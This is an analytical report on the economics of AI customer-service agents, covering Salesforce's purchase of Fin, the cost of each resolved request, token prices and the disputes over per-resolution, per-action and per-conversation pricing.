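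Intercom kept its help desk but made Fin usable without it. Businesses could load their help articles from any public web page, including one hosted by Zendesk, a larger competitor, and Traynor said this brought in many more users. In 2023 McCabe guessed that Intercom might one day run its own model, and in 2026 it did, with Apex. That spring the company renamed itself Fin. *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that by June the agent was resolving more than two million requests a week for about 12,000 organisations.

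How far other vendors could repeat what Intercom did is uncertain. Salesforce, HubSpot and Zendesk, like Intercom, have tens of thousands of paying customers whose live conversations they can test on. But Intercom worked only on customer service, and its founders were willing to put the seat business at risk, whereas Salesforce sells to nearly every department of a company and answers to shareholders every quarter. HubSpot and Zendesk have both built service agents that customers pay for, HubSpot through credits and Zendesk through automated resolutions. Most established vendors therefore seem able to build an agent people will buy, but building one as good as Fin took three years of steady work on a single problem.

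### Salesforce's purchases in 2026

Salesforce was already preparing to buy Fin by the time Fin had its new name. Within two months of closing that deal, Salesforce agreed to buy Braze and Cresta. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) is the source for the prices and dates of the Braze and Cresta deals.

| Company | Business | Price | Announced | Stage in early December 2026 |
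|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Customer service agent and help desk | about $3.6 billion | 15 June | Completed |
| Braze | Marketing technology | about $5.6 billion | 20 October | Agreed |
| Cresta | Customer service automation | $2.7 billion (reported) | 3 November | Agreed |

The three companies together cost nearly $12 billion, almost half of which is going into marketing, where the evidence for agents is weakest. Salesforce can afford that, unlike most start-ups. In the six months to July it spent $27 billion, most of it borrowed, on its own shares.

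Salesforce said its main reason for buying Fin was speed. Agentforce is highly customisable, so a business has to decide and build a lot before its agent can answer anyone. Fin comes ready-made, and Salesforce described it as especially suitable for small businesses and some mid-sized ones that need to start quickly. Salesforce also wanted the Apex model, the engineers who made it and Fin's customers. Revenue was a minor consideration, as Salesforce expected Fin and Contentful, a content management company it was buying at the same time, to add $200 million between them by the end of January, to a total of about $46 billion.

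The purchase could easily be read as an admission that Agentforce had fallen short. Salesforce had been selling service agents for more than a year and a half. It trains its own language model for such work and already holds the service records of many businesses. Yet it paid $3.6 billion for a company whose main product does the same job, and praised that product for beating the best general models. Two months after completing the deal, it agreed to buy Cresta, another customer service automation company.

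Agentforce's sales do not fit that explanation very well, since its ARR had tripled in the year before the deal. The other explanation is that Fin serves customers whom Agentforce did not suit. Fin handles two million resolutions a week for 12,000 organisations, an average of about 170 each, though some users, including Anthropic, are very large. A business with only 170 requests a week is unlikely to pay consultants to design an agent. Copying Apex would also have taken a long time, because Intercom trained it on years of its own service conversations.

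Both explanations are probably right, but for different customers. Salesforce had built a platform that large companies with technical staff would buy, but not a service agent that a small company could simply switch on. It would take a trial of both agents on the same requests to find out whether Fin is also better at the work itself for a large company with complicated rules. If Salesforce started moving its largest service customers to Apex, that would be a bad sign for the original Agentforce.

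Salesforce's purchase of Fin is evidence that one of the largest software companies preferred buying an agent to building one. It does not show that older software companies can't build agents, because Fin's maker was an established software company.

Seat vendors also lack the systems to bill for usage. In the summer Salesforce made a smaller purchase, m3ter, whose software meters and bills usage, and said it needed this for the usage and outcome pricing that AI requires. While a vendor that charges by the seat has to know how many people are on the contract, one that charges by the conversation has to count every conversation, decide whether it qualifies, price it under that customer's terms and be able to justify the bill.

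### Letting other companies' agents in

Salesforce has also opened its records to other companies' agents. Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic announced in August 2026, lets salespeople work on Salesforce records without leaving Claude. Its plugin came with 37 ready-made sales skills, such as preparing for a meeting or checking whether a deal is in trouble. Copilot already had a similar plugin by December, when Salesforce released another, ChatGPTforce, which also connects to OpenAI's own agents.

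Suppose a sales manager asks Claude which of this quarter's deals are at risk. Claude retrieves the open deals that the manager has permission to see in Salesforce and picks out one with no customer contact in a month. It can then change the forecast in Salesforce or message the person responsible through Slack, without the manager opening Salesforce's screens. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, told reporters that the permissions and controls a company has set up in Salesforce carry over to the plugin.

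Agents usually reach Salesforce through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model call outside software, or through a command-line interface, which takes typed commands instead of clicks. Benioff said that calls through the two had risen sixfold, and took this as proof that agents increase the use of business software. But few companies had connected agents in this way a year or two ago, so the rise may have started from a small base. Benioff also pointed out that nine of the ten leading AI companies use Salesforce and that their spending on it had risen 435% in a year. Those companies have been growing very fast and hiring salespeople, and companies doing so have always bought sales software. Their spending would be stronger evidence if they were buying Salesforce mainly for agents.

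Salesforce charges for this access. Mike Spencer, a Salesforce finance executive, said that Salesforce and Anthropic both bill for the usage when a customer reaches Salesforce data from Claude, according to Yang Chen's (杨宸) article on the August results, *Salesforce大涨！“软件末日”终结？*. Spencer also expected the connection to move customers to more expensive subscriptions. Some of this money now seems to count as Agentforce revenue, because the ARR figure has included Headless 360 since July. Agentforce revenue could therefore keep growing while other companies' agents do more of the work.

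### What the records are worth

When an outside agent does the work, the established vendor is left with the records and whatever it can charge for them. The shop from the first section, which pays $240,000 a year for 200 seats, is a rough example. If an outside agent takes over all the requests that 50 of its staff used to handle, at 40 requests a day each over 250 working days, it handles 500,000 requests a year. The vendor loses 50 seats, or $60,000 a year.

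To recover the $60,000 through access fees, the vendor would have to charge 12 cents a request, or a little over a cent a call if each request takes ten calls to the records. The shop might well accept that. Looking up a record costs the vendor almost nothing, so the fee would have a higher gross margin than an agent of its own. But at Fin's price of 99 cents, the agent's maker would collect about $495,000 from the same requests. That is about eight times the revenue the vendor would recover, though the maker would have to pay for inference out of it.

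The fee the vendor needs depends heavily on volume. If each employee had been handling only ten requests a day, perhaps because the cases were difficult, the vendor would need 48 cents a request, and the shop would start looking for a way to avoid the fee.

An agent may be able to answer simple questions without access to the system of record. To explain a shop's returns policy, it needs the shop's help articles, which are usually on a public website, and Intercom let businesses import theirs from Zendesk. A refund, however, has to go through the system of record. Agents need that system more as they move from answering questions to taking actions, and this is the best argument established vendors have. Salesforce's Marc Benioff goes further and says that the strongest AI models depend on software like his company's.

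But when asked whether customers care which AI model they use, Benioff compared models to chips and network cables, which customers never think about, and said that most of the value is in the application on top. That is a good argument as long as Salesforce is the application. A salesperson who spends the day in ChatGPT, and sees customer records only when ChatGPT fetches them, may come to think as little about Salesforce as about cables. The business could then replace Salesforce more easily, because its staff would not have to learn a new program.

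Salesforce can sell Anthropic and OpenAI access to its customers' data fairly comfortably while their plugins mostly help salespeople who still have Salesforce seats. Sierra and Decagon, two venture-funded makers of customer service agents, need the same kind of access to customers' orders and accounts, but selling it to them is more awkward because Salesforce has owned Fin, a direct competitor to both, since September. A high fee would make Fin look cheap by comparison, but it would also give the customers they share with Salesforce a reason to keep their service records elsewhere.

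## What one resolved request costs

An agent's maker would collect $495,000 in revenue for the shop's 500,000 requests. Its gross profit depends on what each attempt costs to run and how many attempts succeed.

### Why failed attempts matter

Fin's maker pays for inference in every conversation the agent joins but charges customers only for resolutions. If Fin hands the missing parcel request to an employee, its maker earns nothing, though it has paid for Fin to condense the message, search the shop's documents and perhaps write a draft that failed Fin's own checks. Aisling O'Reilly, Fin's head of pricing, told Chargebee, a billing software company, that Fin carries the whole risk of inference costs and so has a strong incentive to resolve more.

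Call the cost of an attempt c, the resolution rate r and the price of a resolution p. A hundred attempts cost 100 × c and produce 100 × r resolutions, so each resolution costs c/r. If an attempt costs 20 cents and half of the attempts succeed, the vendor pays for two attempts to get one resolution, which therefore costs 40 cents. The gross margin on each resolution is therefore:

gross margin = 1 − c / (r × p)

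A falling resolution rate reduces gross profit more sharply than gross margin. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, imagine an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month at a cost of 10 cents each and earns 99 cents per resolution. If its resolution rate drops from 40% to 25%, gross margin falls from 75% to 60%. Gross profit falls by half, from $2,960 to $1,475 a month, because the company also bills for fewer resolutions.

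### Fin's launch loss and recovery

When Intercom launched Fin, McCabe expected each resolution to cost the company $1.21. It charged $0.99 anyway, partly because McCabe liked how the number looked, he told The Cognitive Revolution. At that price, the expected gross margin was about −22%. Intercom had also tried charging $1.90 per resolution, according to an undated forum post by Jacob Cox, an Intercom employee, who said this was "at cost" on GPT-4. If both accounts are right, the expected cost had fallen by about a third by the time Fin sold at $0.99.

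Intercom has not said what an attempt cost at launch. If 30% of attempts succeeded, an attempt cost about 36 cents by the formula. The table starts from these figures, raises the resolution rate to the 67% that Intercom reported in March 2026, and then also halves the cost of an attempt.

| | At launch | Higher resolution rate | Higher rate and half the cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.36 | $0.36 | $0.18 |
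| Resolution rate | 30% | 67% | 67% |
| Revenue from 100 attempts | $29.70 | $66.33 | $66.33 |
| Cost of 100 attempts | $36.30 | $36.30 | $18.15 |
| Cost per resolution | $1.21 | $0.54 | $0.27 |
| **Gross margin** | −22% | 45% | 73% |

The second and third columns are illustrations, and they are sensitive to the assumed launch rate, for which published figures run from 23% to about 35%. A rate of 23% implies that an attempt cost 28 cents at launch and that the margin in the middle column is 58%, while a rate of 35% implies a cost of 42 cents and a margin of 36%.

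McCabe said in 2025 that Fin had quickly stopped making a loss and "achieved software-level gross margins". Rike and Buchanan point out that Intercom never published a figure. Fin was resolving about 65% of conversations at the time, so to reach a margin of 75%, the bottom of the normal range for software, each attempt could have cost no more than 16 cents, less than half the assumed cost at launch.

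Such a fall is possible because token prices had dropped a great deal since 2023. But Reid said in the same interview that Fin was doing much more work in each conversation, and that the company prioritized a higher resolution rate over a lower cost. Tommy Bettles, who runs financial planning at Fin, told Chargebee in 2026 that improving the margin was a "never-ending" job. Rike and Buchanan credit most of the recovery to the higher resolution rate, but on the assumptions used here, cheaper attempts and a higher resolution rate would contribute about equally to a 75% margin.

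The price in the formula is easier to check. In March 2026 Fin reported nearly $100 million in recurring revenue and almost two million resolutions a week, or about 100 million a year. That is roughly 96 cents per resolution, so large discounts can't have been common.

### What tokens cost now

Model suppliers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). They heavily discount cached input, which is text the model read in a recent call and does not have to process again.

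Suppose an agent answers a question in three calls to one model. In each call it reads 10,000 tokens of instructions, the shop's articles and the conversation so far, and writes 500 tokens. The last column gives the total cost of all three calls without caching.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Three-call answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 30 cents |
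| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 30 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 15 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 7.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.4 cents |

The prices for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, and the price for Fable comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other two prices come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

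Model prices fell fast in the second half of 2026. In June, OpenAI's middle model cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the three-call answer would have cost 19.5 cents instead of 7.5. For a vendor with Fin's price and a 67% resolution rate, that saving adds 18 points of gross margin. The input price of the smallest model, Luna, fell from $1 to 10 cents between June and September. Prices for the most expensive models have changed less. Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth on 9 November, from $10 for input and $50 for output (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

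OpenAI attributes its price cuts to more efficient inference and caching. Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were also reacting to each other and to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose weights anyone can download. The reason matters to vendors because a supplier is more likely to reverse a cut it made to win customers than one that reflects lower costs. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that did best on Salesforce's newest test of agents, will double on 1 January 2027.

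### Using a small model where it will do

Some steps in answering a customer are easy enough for a cheaper model. OpenAI sells Luna for summarising, extracting facts and answering simple questions (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Luna's price is a twentieth of Sol's, so those steps cost very little. Bettles compared using the strongest model for a small feature to giving a Ferrari to someone who needs a Honda Civic. Fin now shows its product managers what each feature costs to run, so that they can choose the model themselves.

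Intercom once spent about $250,000 a month on one easy step, using an OpenAI model to condense customers' messages before the search, Reid told the podcast Chain of Thought. It saved nearly all of that money by switching to a version of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, that it had trained further for the task. Fin was resolving more than a million conversations a week when Reid gave the interview. At that volume, the OpenAI model would have cost about 4 cents an attempt, or roughly six points of gross margin. The volume may have been lower when Intercom was using that model, which would make the saving per attempt larger.

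The cheapest step in resolving a request uses no AI model. *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem* (Rajaram, 2026) gives the example of Notion, a maker of workplace software, which runs fixed steps as ordinary code. A support agent can likewise use code to look up a delivery date and insert it into a standard sentence.

A more expensive model for the hard steps pays for itself only if it resolves enough extra requests. At 99 cents per resolution, each extra percentage point on the resolution rate brings in about one cent per attempt. Moving the three-call answer from Sol to Astra adds 22.5 cents to the cost, so Astra would have to raise the resolution rate by about 23 points. Strong models differ by far less than that in customer service. Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* reports that three later Claude models, including the larger Opus 4.5, did no better than Sonnet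 4.0 at answering questions from a business's documents.

A small extra cost can be worthwhile even if it lowers the gross margin, so a vendor that manages only the margin percentage would turn down some profitable spending. For example, if a vendor spends 19 cents on an attempt instead of 18 and its resolution rate rises from 67% to 69%, its gross margin falls from 72.9% to 72.2%, but its gross profit per attempt rises by a cent.

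### Caching and patience

Caching saves the most on long tasks, in which the agent rereads the same text many times. Suppose a refund takes ten calls to GPT-6.2 Sol. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, each later call reads everything so far plus 1,000 new tokens, and the model writes 300 tokens each time. The ten calls read 145,000 tokens in total, most of them repeats. Handling the refund costs 32 cents at full price and 9 cents with caching, even though OpenAI charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store text for half an hour.

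An agent that answers a single question saves less from caching because the articles it fetches aren't already cached. For coding agents, by contrast, Woolf estimates that reading cached text makes up 96% to 99% of token spending, so a cut in the cache price lowers their bill by almost the same percentage.

Discounts on cached text have also grown. Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for it in October 2025. The rate is a fortieth for Fable 5.2 and a twentieth for OpenAI's newest models.

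A vendor can also pay less by accepting slower replies. OpenAI takes 30% off some models if it can take up to two hours to answer a request, which would suit email but not live chat. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable in fast mode. Fin has little reason to pay that, because in its tests with live customers, slower answers almost always led to more resolutions, including more that customers explicitly confirmed. Reid thinks customers may take a pause as a sign that the agent has done some work.

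### Training a model of one's own

VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Apex, the model Intercom trained to write Fin's answers, ran at about a fifth of the cost of using frontier models directly. Intercom left its price at 99 cents, so it kept the saving.

The effect on the margin depends on how much of each attempt's cost came from the answering model. If the model's share was 60%, cutting its cost by four-fifths would lower the total by 48%, close to the halving in the last column of the table above. If its share was 30%, the total would fall by 24%.

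Established vendors outside customer service have had similar results. Wix, which sells software for building websites, raised the gross margin of its AI app builder Base44 from near zero to about 60% in roughly six months by running its own model, according to Rike and Buchanan. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the gross margin of Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to lawyers, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to −50% by June, after customers began using its agents far more. It turned positive again after Harvey released a model built on an open one from the Chinese company Moonshot, though Harvey made other changes at the same time.

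The research firm Forrester says better open models and training tools are now making this possible for more companies, and names Optimizely, which makes marketing software, as one that has done it. A vendor still needs many specialists. Intercom's AI group grew from about six people to 60 in three years. Reid said much of the effort went into running the models reliably on rented servers, which he found harder than deciding what to train them for.

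Most of that spending counts as research and development, which does not lower gross margin. If each of the 60 people costs $400,000 a year, the group costs $24 million, or about 24 cents for each of Fin's 100 million resolutions. That is about as much as the inference cost in the third column of the table. The group's cost per resolution falls as volume grows, and a vendor with a group of the same size but a tenth of Fin's volume would pay $2.40 per resolution. Training a model therefore makes sense mainly for vendors that handle a great many conversations.

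Falling token prices also reduce Apex's cost advantage. If the frontier model in Intercom's comparison cost as much as OpenAI's middle model did in June, Sol's price has since fallen by at least 60%. Apex would then cost about half as much to run as the market alternative, rather than a fifth, unless Intercom has made it cheaper too. Apex might still be worth using for its higher resolution rate.

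### What makes attempts more expensive

As an agent improves, it takes on harder requests. Reid said Fin needed more tokens than at launch because it was resolving harder questions and giving the model more material.

Longer reasoning also raises the cost. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and suppliers charge for these as output, which costs five times as much as input for every model in the table. If Sol wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning in each of the three calls, the answer would cost 16.5 cents instead of 7.5.

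Checks on the agent's work cost money too. Fin tests its drafts before sending them, and uses other models to prepare documents and analyse conversations. Zendesk uses a second model to judge whether each resolution is genuine before charging for it. Rike and Buchanan argue that vendors should count that check as part of the cost of a resolution. A vendor might recover the cost of a check that catches bad answers before they reach a customer, but a check that only verifies the bill adds cost without helping to resolve the request.

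Voice costs even more. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its live voice model while a conversation is active, so a five-minute call costs 25 cents. If 67% of calls end in a resolution, the voice model alone costs 37 cents per resolved call, about five times the cost of the typed answer on Sol before allowing for failures.

These costs vary widely between attempts. Rajaram quotes Vinay Seshadri of Chargebee as saying that one agent run can cost ten times more than another for the same user on a different day. If 90 of every 100 attempts cost 10 cents and the other ten cost a dollar, those ten account for more than half of the bill. They are probably also the hardest requests, and so the most likely to fail. A vendor can limit these costs by having the agent call an employee sooner, but the agent will then miss some resolutions it would have reached by carrying on.

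### Gartner's forecast

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that workflow costs would rise more than fivefold through 2028. That could happen even while tokens get cheaper, because the cost of a workflow is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. For example, if the price fell by 60%, a workflow that used 12.5 times as many tokens would cost five times as much.

An increase of that size is possible under Gartner's other forecasts. In March, Gartner (2026) estimated that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a standard chatbot for the same task, but expected the supplier's cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. Gartner analyst Will Sommer, quoted by Davison, says a task sent to a reasoning agent costs the supplier at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange. Much of the predicted increase would therefore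 come from replacing simple products with agents, which vendors that already sell agents have partly done.

Spending data fit the general pattern but do not test the forecast. Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many different models. The average cost per token on its service in October was 43% of the April level, yet total spending had gone up, so customers must have bought more than twice as many tokens. Some of those customers were new or had more tasks to run, which would raise total spending without making any workflow longer.

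A fivefold rise in the cost of an attempt would hurt a vendor that kept its price. An attempt that costs 18 cents, the figure in the last column of the table, would cost 91 cents. Even at the 76% resolution rate that Fin reached in September, a resolution would then cost $1.19 and the gross margin would be about −21%, almost exactly where Fin started. But a workflow that costs that much more would probably also do more. McCabe told the Cognitive Revolution that Fin would eventually charge more for requests that save an employee an hour or longer. An agent that still only tells customers where their parcel is should get cheaper to run.

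In January, Gartner (2026) also forecast that an AI resolution in customer service will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees cost per resolution. Its reasons include harder requests, more expensive data centres and AI vendors raising prices to make a profit. The $3 is therefore partly a forecast of what buyers will pay, and a vendor could have a healthy gross margin at that price. Token prices have fallen sharply since January, so the forecast looks less likely than it did, but vendors still have four years to move on to harder requests.

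### Costs outside the token bill

Before an agent can answer requests, someone has to connect it to the customer's systems and adapt it to the customer's rules. Reid said that nearly every other vendor has a specialist tune the agent by hand for each customer, which gets good results quickly but leaves the vendor maintaining a slightly different product for each one. Fin avoids this by giving every customer the same system. Reid was promoting Fin's approach, but the arithmetic supports it for small customers. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends three months setting up one customer, the setup costs $50,000. That is 10 cents per resolution for a customer with 500,000 resolutions, but more than $5 per resolution in the first year for a business with 170 a week, about the average for Fin.

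Set-up work lowers gross margin if the vendor classifies the people doing it as consultants, but not if it classifies them as engineers working on the shared product. Two vendors with the same staff and token costs could therefore report different margins.

Agents also incur fees for using other software. OpenAI charges one cent for each web search an agent makes and a quarter of a cent for each search of stored files, so one web search costs more than a three-call answer on Luna. If the system of record charged 12 cents per request, as in the earlier shop example, the fee would exceed the 9 cents of tokens in the ten-call refund.

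An agent can also waste these resources. In tests by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, agents doing AI research used less than $2 of tokens in a typical run and wasted about $90 of time on specialised chips. Telling the agents to keep the chips busy did not help, because they ran more experiments that nobody needed. A support agent does not rent chips at $7 an hour, so the ratio of waste to token spending should be far lower for a refund. But it can look up the same order five times, and the vendor pays for all five if each lookup carries a fee.

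When Fin fails, one of the shop's employees takes over, so the shop pays for that time and Fin's cost per attempt doesn't include it. A vendor that used its own staff to finish failed requests would have to include their wages. If staff cost $5 per failure and the agent resolved 76% of requests, wages would add about $1.58 to the cost of each resolution, far more than the tokens cost.

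## How agents are priced, and who bears the cost of failure

Vendors charge for agents by the seat, the conversation, the action or the outcome, and in October 2026 Salesforce was selling Agentforce in all four ways, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). Fin's maker absorbs the cost of failed attempts, but other contracts leave some or all of it with the customer.

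### Four ways to charge

Under seat pricing, the customer pays for access whether or not the agent succeeds, and the vendor pays for the extra inference if requests run long. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists an add-on at $125 a month that lets an employee use its agents without limit. Revenue is easy to forecast because the number of seats rarely falls before the contract ends. Seat pricing suits agents that employees use, but a shop's customers hold no seats, and Salesforce's add-on does not cover conversations with them. For those conversations, the closest equivalent to a seat price is a company-wide licence, which gives a business unlimited use for an agreed sum.

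Under conversation pricing, the customer pays each time someone talks to the agent. If the agent fails, the customer pays for both the conversation and the employee who takes over. Longer conversations cost the vendor more, but the fee stays the same. The vendor's revenue depends on how many people write in, which the customer can estimate from earlier years.

Under action pricing, the customer pays for each step, such as looking up an order or updating a record, usually with credits bought in advance. Salesforce sells 100,000 credits for $500 and deducts 20 credits, worth 10 cents, for each action. In its own examples, telling a customer where an order is takes two actions and costs 20 cents, while booking a repair visit takes five and costs 50 cents. The customer pays for the steps whether or not they solve the problem. The vendor loses money on an action only if it uses unusually many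 tokens. The vendor's revenue depends on the number of steps per request as well as the number of requests, and neither side knows how many steps requests will take until the agent has run for a while.

The price list wrongly gives 15 cents as the cost of a phone call with four actions. That is the price of one voice action, so the call costs 60 cents, which matches the list's figure of $180 a month for 300 calls.

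Under outcome pricing, the customer pays only when the agent reaches a defined result, so the vendor bears the cost of failures and long requests. Revenue is harder to predict than under other pricing models because it depends on the resolution rate as well as volume. Outcome pricing is still uncommon. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that 18.7% of companies used it, based on a survey of 830 decision makers in the first half of 2026.

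| Vendor | What the customer pays for | List price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Unlimited use by one employee | $125 a month | August 2026 |
| Salesforce | Conversation | $2.00 | August 2026 |
| Salesforce | Action | $0.10 ($0.15 by voice) | August 2026 |
| Salesforce | Resolution by its ready-made Help Agent | $2.00 | August 2026 |
| Fin | Resolution, or a handoff the business has set up | $0.99 | September 2026 |
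| Fin | Qualified sales lead | $9.99 | September 2026 |
| HubSpot | Resolved conversation | $0.50 | April 2026 |
| HubSpot | Sales lead recommended for contact | $1.00 | April 2026 |
| Zendesk | Automated resolution | $1.50 | October 2026 |

The Fin prices come from Abbas (2026), *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* Abbas, who works for Macha, which sells a competing agent, found them unchanged two weeks after Salesforce completed its purchase. The Zendesk price comes from AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons*. Customers who make no commitment pay $2.00, according to My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*. The two prices for sales leads are far apart partly because Fin has talked to the person and passed them on, while HubSpot's agent only recommends someone for the sales team to approach.

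List prices can also change during a contract. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) allows the company to change how many credits each kind of use consumes, and unused credits expire when the contract ends. In August the card had no rate for outside agents that read or change Salesforce records, so customers who connected Claude could not work out what that access would eventually cost.

### One month of 10,000 requests

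Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests in a month and each attempt costs the vendor 36 cents, the figure assumed earlier for Fin at launch. The vendor spends $3,600 however many the agent resolves. The table compares an agent that resolves 65% of requests with one that resolves 40%.

| Contract | Revenue at 65% | Gross margin | Revenue at 40% | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 per conversation | $20,000 | 82% | $20,000 | 82% |
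| $0.10 per action, five actions per request | $5,000 | 28% | $5,000 | 28% |
| $2.00 per resolution | $13,000 | 72% | $8,000 | 55% |
| $1.50 per resolution | $9,750 | 63% | $6,000 | 40% |
| $0.99 per resolution | $6,435 | 44% | $3,960 | 9% |
| $0.50 per resolution | $3,250 | −11% | $2,000 | −80% |

At Fin's price per resolved request, the weaker agent brings in 38% less revenue and 87% less gross profit than the better one. At $2 per conversation, the vendor's revenue and margin are the same with either agent, and the shop bears the cost of failures. The shop pays the equivalent of $3.08 per request resolved by the better agent and $5.00 per request resolved by the weaker one, plus the cost of its own staff handling the rest. Charging per conversation protects the vendor only until the contract ends, because a shop paying $5.00 will probably look for another supplier.

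A flat licence protects the vendor's margin when the agent fails to resolve requests, but not when the number of requests rises. If the shop paid $10,000 a month for unlimited use, the gross margin would be 64% at either resolution rate. If requests doubled, the margin would fall to 28%.

HubSpot may run its agent for much less than 36 cents, so the bottom row does not mean it loses money. HubSpot reports that its agent resolves 65% of conversations, so it collects an average of 32.5 cents per attempt and breaks even if an attempt costs that much. A 75% margin would require a cost of about 8 cents per attempt, roughly what the three-call answer on GPT-6.2 Sol costs.

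### Why Salesforce kept changing its prices

Salesforce introduced each new pricing scheme in response to a complaint about an earlier one. Agentforce went on sale in autumn 2024 at $2 per conversation. Customers were shocked by the price and unsure what counted as a conversation, according to Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, a firm that helps companies negotiate software contracts. The fee was also the same however much work the agent did.

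Salesforce added credits in May 2025. It explained the change by comparing a lawyer who charges $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn for $30. Credits also made simple work much cheaper. Telling a customer where an order was now cost 20 cents instead of $2, and a request had to use 20 actions to cost as much as the old fee.

Customers asked for steadier pricing because credits made their bills harder to predict. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that Benioff described a return to per-user prices and company-wide licences. He also thought Salesforce could justify charging three to four times as much for tools that were up to ten times as valuable.

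In June 2026 Salesforce announced the Help Agent, a service agent that businesses can switch on without building it themselves, at $2 per resolution. The 2024 price was also $2, but Salesforce now bears the cost when the agent fails to resolve a conversation. Salesforce also stopped metering the agent's use of customer data, which it otherwise charges for. On Salesforce's own help site, agents resolve about 64% of conversations, and at that rate the new price averages $1.28 per conversation. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* says vendors are adopting such prices to calm customers' worries about token costs.

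By August, Salesforce was also offering large customers contracts tied to extra revenue or saved costs. According to Dong Jing's (董静) *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, which retells a report by The Information, Benioff wants to charge $2 because the agent earned the customer $20 or $40, not because it finished a call. Wilkinson (2026), in *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*, describes a large US platform whose agent handles 1,500 interactions a day with merchants who have stopped trading. Salesforce was discussing either an outcome contract, the least predictable arrangement, or an unlimited licence, the most predictable, with that customer.

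Salesforce kept the older schemes on its price list. Bill Patterson, who runs its main applications, conceded at an investor session in September that the company's early AI pricing had been too fragmented. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) warned the same month that Salesforce was multiplying its pricing models again and risked new friction with customers. A customer still cannot combine credit-based and per-conversation pricing in the same Salesforce installation.

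### What outcome pricing rewards

The best argument for outcome pricing is that it pays the vendor to improve the agent. In the example above, each additional percentage point in the resolution rate earns the vendor $99 a month at Fin's price. At $2 per conversation, the same improvement earns nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. Under action pricing, a vendor that improves its agent to settle a request in three steps instead of five loses 20 cents of revenue per request.

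Outcome pricing also makes the agent easier to sell. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom manager named Lynch argues that pricing per conversation leads buyers to ask how low the price can go, and that charging the model's cost plus a margin leads them to question the margin. With outcome pricing, customers can review what Fin resolved and judge its value themselves. That probably helped in 2023, when many buyers doubted that an agent would work at all.

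Counted resolutions include cases where the customer gave up, so a vendor could raise its revenue by making it harder to reach a human. None of the evidence shows a vendor doing this, but the contract discourages it only through its rules on what counts as a resolution. The vendor also has a reason to abandon expensive requests early.

Buyers can also game the price. A shop that invites every customer to speak to an employee at the end of the chat may avoid paying for some requests the agent had already finished.

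### Disputes over what counts

Zendesk began charging per resolution in August 2024, according to IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*, and some customers objected to how it counted resolutions. One user on Zendesk's forum checked 100 requests and found that the automatic reply had not resolved about 30% of them. In busy seasons, that user's staff might take longer than the 72-hour waiting period to answer, so a request could be counted as resolved while the customer was still waiting. Another user, Rachel Martin, complained that Zendesk counted a message telling customers the office was closed as a resolution. Zendesk's AI check on each resolution ought to catch a case like Martin's.

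Since 12 March 2026, Fin has charged for outcomes, a wider category than resolutions, and a transfer to an employee can be free or cost 99 cents. The business using Fin pays if it wrote the transfer into a procedure, but not if Fin transfers the customer under the business's general escalation rules. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation can count as resolved even when the customer asks for a person, if the business told Fin to collect details before the transfer and the customer leaves without giving them.

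Salesforce's figures show how much the count of resolutions can vary. In June it reported that agents on its help site had handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. In August it reported more than 5 million conversations, with 64% resolved. If it had counted the same way both times, the agents would have resolved only about a quarter of the roughly 700,000 conversations in between, so it more likely changed its definition of a resolution. At $2 per resolution, a six-point difference would change the bill of a shop with 10,000 requests a month by $1,200 a month.

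Mansfield advises buyers to include in the order form examples of what does and doesn't count as a resolution, along with a procedure for disputes. Contracts tied to revenue are harder still, because somebody has to decide what caused a sale. Dong cites guidance from the payments company Stripe that sales may rise because of marketing or the season instead of the software. A randomised comparison like Tannenbaum's would settle the question, but the shop would have to turn the agent off for some visitors and forgo any sales it would have brought in.

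### Budgets and accounts

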